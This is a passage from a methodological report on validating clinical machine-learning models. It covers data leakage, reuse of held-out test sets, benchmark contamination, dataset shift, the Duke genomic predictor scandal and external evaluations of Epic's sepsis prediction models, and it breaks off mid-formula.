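When the real signal is weak, leakage can make a nearly useless model look promising. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, used 124,427 heart recordings from 7,412 people. When they split the data by person, the correlation between predicted and measured blood pressure was between 0.29 and 0.38, and the models barely beat a rule that gave everyone the median. When they split by recording, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.65. The comparison is imperfect because the split by person capped each person at six recordings, while the split by recording used all of them, including more than 3,000 from one person. Some earlier studies had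 reported correlations as high as 0.95, but Mousavi and colleagues point out that many of these studies were small or did not keep the people in the training and test data separate.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* gives more direct evidence of the mechanism, using brain-wave recordings from people with and without major depression. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.9996 when the researchers split the recordings by segment and 0.939 when they split them by person. They then trained a classifier to identify the person each segment came from, without giving it any diagnoses, and looked up the diagnosis of the person it identified. This method reached an AUC of 1.000 for depression. A model can therefore get a perfect score on this dataset without learning anything about depression, though the 0.939 suggests that the recordings also contain some real signal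 of it.

The size of the inflation varies a lot. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, cites one dataset on which accuracy was 94% when researchers split the data by slice and 66% when they split it by person. Only two of the 44 studies met all three of the review's criteria for rigour. From these cases, I would guess that the inflation is worst when the data contain only faint signs of the disease but strong signs of who the person is.

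### Processing before the split

Splitting by person fixes this problem but not others. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, list eight types of leakage. They gathered 22 papers across 17 fields that reported such errors, affecting 294 studies in all. By May 2024, their online list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields. In one radiology review on the list, 39 of 50 papers had problems.

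We can infer little from these counts about how common leakage is, because they cover only known cases. Kapoor and Narayanan did not sample the literature systematically, and they call their total a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. They also define leakage broadly. One of their eight types is a test set drawn from the wrong population, which belongs under Premise 3 in this report.

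Several types of leakage come from processing the data before splitting it. Suppose the sepsis team worries that only 800 of its 10,000 patients developed sepsis, so it copies their records until there are as many as for the 9,200 others. Each septic patient now appears 11 or 12 times. If the team then splits the records, practically every septic patient in the test data will also be in the training data. Splitting first and copying only within the training data avoids this leak.

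Filling in missing values can leak information from the test data into training. Kapoor and Narayanan reran four studies of civil war prediction in which complex models had appeared to beat logistic regression. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two others had misused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth had used inputs that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four.

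Some of these mistakes have little effect. If the sepsis team replaced missing lactate results with the average over all 10,000 patients instead of the 7,000 training patients, the two averages would be almost identical. The risk is greater when the processing uses the outcomes, as in the gene-selection studies, or uses a flexible method to estimate each missing value from similar patients. It is safest to split the data first and fit every later step on the training data alone.

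### Inputs that record the outcome

A model can also learn from an input that exists only because someone already knows, or suspects, the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), a review, compared models with and without the measurements that define the disease. Accuracy was 92.5% to 97.5% without them and 98.75% to 100% with them.

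In sepsis, orders for antibiotics and blood cultures can reveal the outcome a model is meant to predict, just as lactate orders can, because doctors often place them before the patient meets the formal criteria. An alert that uses such orders as inputs will fire for the right patients, but their doctors will already suspect sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how far this explained the performance of the first Epic sepsis model, a product from a large supplier of hospital record systems. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The model rescored each patient every 20 minutes, and they took the highest score up to a cut-off time:

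| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis stays, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Most of the model's apparent ability came from the period when its predictions were least useful.

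Part of the fall probably occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model less data and gives a septic patient fewer scores from which to take the highest. A model with no information should score 0.5 in a fair comparison, so the comparison that produced 0.47 may have been somewhat unfair to the model. Kamran and colleagues ran further analyses to adjust for the reduced data.

Epic has since replaced the first version of its sepsis model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that using antibiotics as an input may have contributed to that version's poor results. When they evaluated the second version using only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, its AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 across four health systems, so this kind of leakage is avoidable.

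The definition of the outcome can also overlap with the model's inputs. The Sepsis-3 criteria that Wong and colleagues used count an infection as suspected when a patient has both a culture and antibiotics, so a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input is given part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that counting only predictions made before culture and antibiotic orders lowered a model's AUC slightly under one definition and not at all under two others.

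A separate dataset will not expose this fault, because doctors at the second hospital also order antibiotics for suspected sepsis. The sepsis team has to prevent it when designing the alert. The alert makes one prediction six hours after arrival, so it should use only information that was in the record by then and exclude patients whom doctors were already treating for sepsis. Someone who knows how the ward works needs to check this, because the time on a record may be when a nurse typed it rather than when the event occurred.

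### The best of 50 versions

Even a test set with no leakage stops being independent if a team repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team has 200 test patients and 50 versions, each of which is right for 80% of patients in the long run. The standard error of a measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, so some versions will score 77% and others 83% by chance. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of the 50 scores will on average be about 86%, or about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. If the team picks that version and reports 86%, it overstates the model's accuracy on new patients, which is still 80%.

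As in tuning, though, the scores of real versions tend to rise and fall together. Exactly one of two independent versions would be right on about 64 of the 200 patients. Suppose instead that this happens on only 13 patients, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. Most of the luck is then shared, because an easy set of test patients raises all 50 scores together. Picking the highest score benefits only from the luck that differs between versions, so the expected best score falls to about 83%.

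Choosing an alert threshold on the test data has the same fault. Suppose the sepsis company wants 80% sensitivity, lowers the threshold until the alert fires for 64 of the 80 test patients with sepsis, and then reports a sensitivity of 80%. The company would have got that figure however good or bad the model was, so it no longer measures the model's performance, even though on average it is only about one point too high. The true sensitivity at that threshold could easily be from 70% to 87%.

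Held-out scores become more misleading when each result guides the next attempt. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows this with random data. It used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. A hypothetical analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then combined 500 of them by vote into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data, although no classifier could truly beat 50%.

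The 63% comes from adding up many small shifts. In the held-out data, each attribute that passes the check is shifted in the right direction by about 0.015 standard deviations on average. One shift that small is useless, but across 500 attributes the shifts add up to about 7.6, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of 500, to about 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63% of the time. The analyst never trained on the held-out cases and only used them to check one attribute at a time.

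### A holdout that tolerates reuse

Collecting fresh patients for every check would solve the problem, but it is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed instead to limit what the analyst learns from each check. Their method, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst has full access to the training data. The program alone has access to the held-out data, and it starts with a tolerance, such as 0.04, and a budget.
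2. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its score on both sets.
3. The program adds random noise to the tolerance and checks whether the two scores differ by more than that.
4. If they don't, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
5. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

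The noise hides any single patient's contribution, so the analyst can't gradually fit the model to the quirks of particular patients. Only models that overfit the training data use up the budget. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting the held-out data, but its answers could be off by up to 0.04.

In theory, the number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of held-out patients, as long as few models overfit. But for 50 models, a tolerable error of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about five million patients. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. A hospital with 1,000 test patients would be relying on the simulations rather than the theorem's guarantee.

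Thresholdout was designed for averages over patients, but the AUC, a common measure for medical products, is an average over pairs of patients. Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, adapted the method and extended some of its guarantees to the AUC. In their simulations, it substantially reduced overfitting to the test data but made the reported performance slightly less certain. The AUC is harder to protect than accuracy because a single patient can affect it more. In the sepsis data, changing one of the 1,000 test patients can move accuracy by at most 0.001, but changing one of the 80 with sepsis can move the AUC by up to 0.0125. Hiding that patient's effect therefore requires about 12 times as much noise.

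A cruder approach, in which the custodian of the data answers only "pass" or "fail", may suit small test sets better. Each answer allows only two next steps, so a company that submits five successive versions has at most 31 possible versions it could have tested, and a statistician can correct for all of them in advance. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops procedures of this kind for medical algorithms that change over time.

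### How much reuse matters in practice

According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the theoretical guarantee for a held-out set becomes meaningless once an analyst who uses each result to choose the next check has made as many checks as there are cases in the set. This describes the worst case, and machine-learning researchers have reused some public test sets for years, mostly without badly inflating their results.

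*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors could repeatedly check their models against one held-out set, which determined a public ranking. The organisers used a second set only once, to decide the final result. Comparing results on the two sets showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. Other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), accuracy generally dropped on the new pictures, but little or none of the drop was due to reuse, and models that were better on the old set were also better on the new one.

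That paper's explanation is that the models resemble each other, as in the example of 50 versions, so luck does less to raise the best score. Another explanation is that researchers often check only whether a model beat the previous best, which reveals little about the test data.

This is good evidence that a reused test set can still be useful, but it applies poorly to small clinical datasets. The standard ImageNet test uses 50,000 pictures. If 50 independent versions of a model each had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score only about 0.4 percentage points too high on a test of that size, but more than 6 points too high on a test of 200 patients. Reuse is a serious concern when the test set has a few hundred patients, the versions differ a lot and the team sees detailed results each time. It is a much smaller concern when a team uses the same 50,000 patients a second time to check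 a small update.

### Models that have already seen the test

Many companies now start from a general-purpose model that another firm trained on text and images, much of it from the internet. Even if such a company splits its own data perfectly, its test set may include material from the original model's training data, because exam questions, case reports and image collections are often public.

Singhal and colleagues at Google, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), checked whether the questions used to test Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, appeared in its training text. They counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or 512 consecutive characters, appeared there. Overlap ranged from 0.9% in a set of licensing-exam questions to 48% in a genetics set. The model scored slightly higher on overlapping questions in six of nine sets, but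 the difference was statistically significant in only one, where it was 4.6 points. So contamination doesn't always inflate a score by much. However, a search for exact text misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't repeat it without the training data.

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced images in popular brain-tumour collections to an earlier public release, the same 3,064 slices that Li and Oluwadare used. In one collection it traced 201 of the 1,600 test images, and 192 of those (95.5%) had another slice from the same patient in the training data. In a second collection, all the traced test images did. The share among untraced images is unknown. The copying also undermines some tests that look external, because a developer who trained on the original release and tested on the later collection would be testing on some of the same patients.

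*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pathology slides in words. A test case that leaks into such a model's training data can expose much more than a label, because the data may include the full written report on the case. The model could then answer by recalling the report, and its benchmark score would not show whether it had read the slide.

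The sepsis company faces little of this risk because its hospital's records were never public. For a product built on a general-purpose model, the best protection is private test data collected after the model's training ended.

### Keeping the test data locked away

The practical remedy for most of these problems is to keep the test data where the developers can't see or use them. *FDA Would Like to Join You in the Sandbox* (Lenz and Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the FDA's draft guidance recommends this practice, called sequestration. The company should also lock the model before testing it, so that everyone knows which product the result applies to.

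The independence of held-out data depends partly on who holds the labels. If the sepsis team keeps the 1,000 outcomes on its own server, outsiders have to trust that nobody on the team looked at them. A custodian can instead send the team only the inputs and have it return its predictions. The team then can't tune the model to the outcomes, but it can still study the patients and adjust the model to suit them. The strictest arrangement is for the custodian to run the locked software itself and release only the final results. Competitions work somewhat like this. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a third party holds the final test data in competitions, whereas in most research the person building the model has the whole dataset.

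Sequestering a test set keeps it independent only until the company acts on the result. If an alert fails on 1,000 held-out patients, and the company changes the threshold and tests it again on them, their data has influenced the product. The second result is weaker evidence, and a cautious company would collect data from new patients.

### The Duke genomic predictors

A scandal at Duke University showed how badly validation can fail when developers control both the data and the analysis. In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues reported that patterns of gene activity in a tumour could predict which chemotherapy would work. They derived the patterns from cancer cells grown in the laboratory and tested them on tumours from patients, so the test appeared to use data from a separate source.

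Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, biostatisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the results and could not. *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009) describes the errors they found when they reconstructed the analysis from the published data. Some gene lists were off by one row, so they named the genes next to the ones the software had chosen. For some drugs the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" were reversed, which could have steered patients towards the treatment least likely to help them. Some test samples appeared more than once, and a few of these were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

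The Duke researchers defended their work by citing a validation they described as blinded, which used data from a European breast cancer trial. European co-authors on that study said it had not been blinded, because the Duke group had received the patients' outcomes.

By then Duke was running three trials that used the predictors to choose chemotherapy for patients with lung or breast cancer. The university suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked outside experts to review the methods. Baggerly and Coombes reported errors in newly posted validation data, but the university did not pass their report to the reviewers, and the trials restarted in early 2010. That July, the newsletter *The Cancer Letter* reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. Duke then suspended the trials again and later ended them. The researchers retracted the main papers, and in 2015 a US government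 office found that Potti had committed research misconduct.

The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, reviewed the affair in *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). It recommended that developers confirm a candidate test on independent samples and, where feasible, stay blind to the outcomes until they have locked the whole computational procedure and applied it. It also recommended that they make data and code available and lock the entire test before a trial uses it to guide treatment.

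These measures address different failures. A custodian who held the outcomes would have settled the argument over blinding, and would probably have noticed if predictions came out backwards. Errors like the slipped gene lists can be found by rerunning the code, which Baggerly and Coombes could have done much sooner if Duke had released it. Fraud is harder to stop, but it is much more difficult to commit when another institution holds the outcomes.

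## How hospitals, patients and equipment differ from the development data

Withholding test data from developers stops them from fitting their product to it. But the test patients still come from the same hospital as the training patients (Premise 3), so a model can score well on both groups by relying on a pattern that holds only at that hospital.

### Two scanners

Suppose a hospital supplies chest scans of 500 patients with a lung disease and 500 without it. Every patient with the disease went through scanner A, which stands next to the lung clinic, and all the others went through scanner B. Scanner A leaves a faint bright strip along the edge of each scan. A company splits the patients at random, 700 for development and 300 for testing, and hands the test data to a custodian.

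A model that uses only the edge of the picture will classify all 300 test patients correctly. The company will discard a model that uses the lungs and classifies 90% of patients correctly, because it will score worse on both the tuning and test data. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would lead to the same choice. At a hospital that has only scanner A, the chosen model will classify every patient as having the disease.

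The strip is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. Real shortcuts usually predict the label less completely, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose scanner A imaged 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The scanner alone would give an AUC of 0.80. Suppose the signs in the lungs also give an AUC of 0.80, with normally distributed scores that are unrelated to the scanner among patients with the same diagnosis. A model that combines the two will then have an AUC of about 0.90. At a hospital with one scanner, its AUC will be 0.80. At a hospital where scanner B imaged 80% of the diseased patients and 20% of the healthy ones, its AUC will be about 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

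### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed the same effect with real X-rays. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They then trained a standard image-recognition network, with about seven million weights, to detect pneumonia. At NIH and Mount Sinai they kept each patient's images on one side of the split, and for pneumonia they used the Indiana images only for testing. The AUCs were:

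| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did clearly worse on patients from the other system than on new patients from their own. Their drops at Indiana were small enough to be due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

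The model had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled data, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when Zech and colleagues tested it on the two hospital systems separately. The pooled figure was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data but only 20% of the other images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

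The network could apply much of that rule because X-rays contain signs of where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. Cropping out the markers would not have hidden the source, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

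These comparisons alone don't show how much the shortcut mattered, because the hospital systems differed in other ways. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was also labeled positive when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

So Zech and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of each group overall. They varied only how the cases divided between the two systems:

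| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both together | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, while the score at Indiana did not improve and may have fallen. The Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction, so the size of any fall is unclear. The difference between the two columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

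A model that relies on a shortcut can still be useful. The model trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai training images had the highest AUC at Indiana, 0.815, probably because it had far more training images than the balanced model. But its internal test AUC of 0.931 badly overstated how well it would perform there.

Shortcuts also exist inside a single hospital. Another network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it was right for all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed the reversal only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A model that used the differences between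 departments to predict pneumonia would keep scoring well at Mount Sinai until the hospital replaced a machine or changed where it placed patients.

Testing at another hospital won't reveal a shortcut that works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung could pass at every hospital that tests it on treated patients, but miss the untreated patients in the emergency department who most need the diagnosis. The same problem occurs when a sepsis alert relies on antibiotic orders.

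Zech and colleagues used a 2018 network that shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels. This removes fine detail from the lungs and may push a model towards cruder cues, so newer networks that keep the detail may depend less on shortcuts. But they can presumably recognise a scanner at least as well, and training still reinforces any feature that predicts the label. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, a review by Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), still lists scanner calibration and software updates among the things that disrupt imaging models, citing studies from 2019 to 2025.

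### Kinds of dataset shift

Relying on a shortcut is one way a model can fail when data change. Statisticians describe such changes with the joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs x and outcome y. For the sepsis alert, x is what the record contains six hours after arrival, and y is whether the patient develops sepsis. Dataset shift means that p(x, y) differs between the development data and the place where the model is used.

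The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the mix of patients, p(y|x) is the risk for a patient with given inputs, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, and p(x|y) is how patients with or without the disease appear in the data. Butler and colleagues pair p(x) with p(y|x) and p(y) with p(x|y), and define four basic shifts in which one term changes while the other in its pair stays fixed. The table applies these shifts to a model that does not change. Its last row also includes changes in how hospitals record the outcome, which can alter every term except p(x).

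| What changes | Clinical example | AUC | Calibration | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, p(x) | A model built on younger patients meets older ones | Rises or falls with the mix | Holds if the model was right about such patients | Follows the new mix |
| Prevalence, p(y) | The disease is rarer at the second hospital but looks the same | Unchanged | Off by a predictable amount | Falls as the disease gets rarer |
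| Relation of inputs to outcome, p(y\|x) | A new treatment protocol prevents some cases | Usually falls | Fails | Usually falls |
| Measurement or labelling | A different scanner, or a new definition of sepsis | Depends on the change | Usually fails | Depends on the change |

A change in inputs can lower the AUC of a model whose predictions are as accurate as before. In the sepsis company's test results, 200 of the 1,000 patients had a predicted risk of 15% or more. If a second hospital's ward admitted only patients like those 200, with the same rates of sepsis in each risk group, the AUC would fall from 0.86 to 0.68 because the easy comparisons, between very sick and fairly healthy patients, would be gone. When AUC drops, researchers therefore have to distinguish the effect of case mix from model failure.

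The revised version of Epic's sepsis model shows a similar pattern in practice. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The paper attributes the decline to the fact that risk varies less among sicker patients.

A model makes errors when the relation between its inputs and the outcome changes. Suppose a hospital starts giving early treatment to every patient with high lactate, and fewer of them go on to develop sepsis. Nothing in the inputs would look unusual, but the alert would still assign these patients a high risk because its weights come from data collected when doctors treated them later.

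Measurement changes have more varied effects. If the second hospital's monitors read every heart rate five beats per minute too high, a logistic regression will add the same amount to each patient's log-odds of sepsis. The ranking of patients and the AUC stay the same, but every predicted risk is too high and more alerts fire. If the change adds random error, as when patients report their own weight instead of being weighed, the AUC usually falls.

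Labels can change too. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. In 2016, the Sepsis-3 criteria redefined sepsis, replacing signs of inflammation with signs of organ damage.

Butler and colleagues think several of these differences usually occur together in healthcare. A rural hospital may have older patients, less sepsis, different monitors and different practices for ordering lactate tests, so a single drop in performance may have four causes.

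### Prevalence and predictive value

A shift in prevalence is the simplest to calculate. Suppose a specialist clinic uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 30% of whom have the disease. The test detects 270 of the 300 cases and wrongly flags 70 of the other 700 patients, so its positive predictive value is 270/340, or 79%.

A general practice then uses the same test on 1,000 patients, 3% of whom have the disease. The test finds 27 of the 30 cases and raises 97 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 27/124, or 22%. The AUC, sensitivity and specificity are the same as at the clinic, but almost four in five positive results are now wrong, compared with about one in five there. Negative results are more reliable, with 99.7% correct instead of 95%.

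The drop in prevalence from 30% to 3% also makes the predicted risks too high. If nothing else has changed, each patient's odds of disease equal the predicted odds multiplied by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, which is (3/97)/(30/70), or about 0.072. A patient with a predicted risk of 50% therefore has an actual risk of about 7%. A developer who knows the new prevalence can correct every prediction with this ratio.

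The correction works only if patients with the disease look the same in both places, and so do patients without it. This is often doubtful. People who see a general practitioner tend to be at an earlier stage of disease than people a specialist has agreed to see, so sensitivity may fall along with prevalence.

Both effects appear in the pneumonia study. Zech and colleagues reset the threshold for each test so that sensitivity stayed at 95%. The Mount Sinai model's positive predictive value was 48% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at NIH, and its specificity fell from 43% to 18%. Nearly all of the fall in predictive value came from the lower prevalence at NIH, because the predictive value there would have been only about 2% even if specificity had stayed at 43%.

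### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic released its first sepsis model, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Epic built it from the pooled data of three health organisations. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the data covered 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) trace that range to studies at three sites. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

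The University of Michigan's hospital system was not one of the three organisations. In 2021 its researchers published an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6 on the model's 100-point scale, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

The model's AUC was 0.63. It set off alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Its positive predictive value was 12%. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. In 183 of the cases the model caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time, so about one in 38 alerted stays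 offered a clear chance to improve on what the doctors had already done.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted by Jercich, it said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward nurses and doctors. Epic also objected that the study left out the local analysis and tuning that hospitals should do before using the model, and said doctors might have missed the 183 patients without it.

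The point about thresholds is fair regarding the number of alerts, but at a higher threshold the model would have missed even more than 67% of the cases, and changing the threshold doesn't affect the AUC. The point about tuning is stronger, though it also weakens Epic's own figures. If the model needs local adjustment before it works well, a hospital can't predict much about its own results from an AUC measured at three other organisations.

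In a separate study of nine other hospitals, Patel and colleagues found that the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest AUCs came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis, which occurred in about 12% of stays there and between 4% and 8% at the others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Patel and colleagues then pooled these hospitals with two Michigan evaluations and found an AUC of 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range.

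### How much the definition of sepsis explains

Epic and Michigan measured different outcomes. Epic counted a patient as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Michigan used clinical criteria closer to those of the US government's health agencies. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition of sepsis and not the one that matters to patients.

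There is good evidence that such choices can produce a gap this large. When Kamran and colleagues scored the model on Michigan patients, changing which predictions they counted lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.62, with the same patients and the same definition of sepsis. It is uncertain whether an effect of that size explains Epic's own figures. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that an outside study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

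That paper also measures the effect of the sepsis definition alone, though for the revised model. It tested the model on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition public health officials use for surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

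Even when Wong and colleagues applied the same definition, Sepsis-3, at four health systems, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That spread must come from the patients, how staff test and treat them, or how each system records its data. Definitions and timing probably account for much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, while differences between hospitals probably account for most of the variation among outside evaluation sites.

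For a hospital deciding whether to buy the model, a mismatch in definitions is as serious as a drop in accuracy. Splitting Epic's data differently would not have revealed the mismatch, because the training and test patients would both have had billing labels. Another institution found it by scoring the model against the outcome it wanted to prevent.

### The revised model

In June 2022, Epic told a trade publication that it had changed the model to improve its accuracy and make its alerts more useful, according to *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* in Becker's Hospital Review. The second version combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum. More importantly, each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic told Wong and colleagues that its own validation at three sites found AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86.

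Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 patient encounters after the new version went live at the four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site and every threshold. The improvement is real, but so is the remaining variation:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the revised model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which sensitivity is 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
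| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Sensitivity is the same in every column because the researchers chose the threshold separately for each site. A hospital cannot copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more sepsis starts before admission, because those cases are simpler than ones that develop during a long hospital stay.

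The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce sensitivity there to about 42%, though an alert could have given little warning of sepsis already present within an hour of arrival.

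*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* evaluated the revised model at nine more hospitals, all part of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US. The model ran silently, so its scores could not influence the doctors. At a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity, it caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but it flagged 21% of all encounters and only 11% of those flags were correct. Its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. In Wong and colleagues' study, the equivalent fall was at most 0.02, so how much the model depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis may vary between hospitals.

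All the sites in both studies had first trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how the revised model performs at a hospital that skips this step. Epic told Wong and colleagues that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. The original's results in outside evaluations have been mixed, with AUCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

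### Methods meant to withstand shift

Machine-learning researchers have produced many methods for building models that tolerate changes in hospitals, patients and equipment, and some work well when their assumptions hold. A company could skip the second dataset if these methods could guarantee good performance elsewhere.

Importance weighting deals with a change in inputs. It trains the model as if the development data had the same mix of patients as the new hospital, by giving each patient the weight

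w(x) = p_new(x) / p_dev(x)

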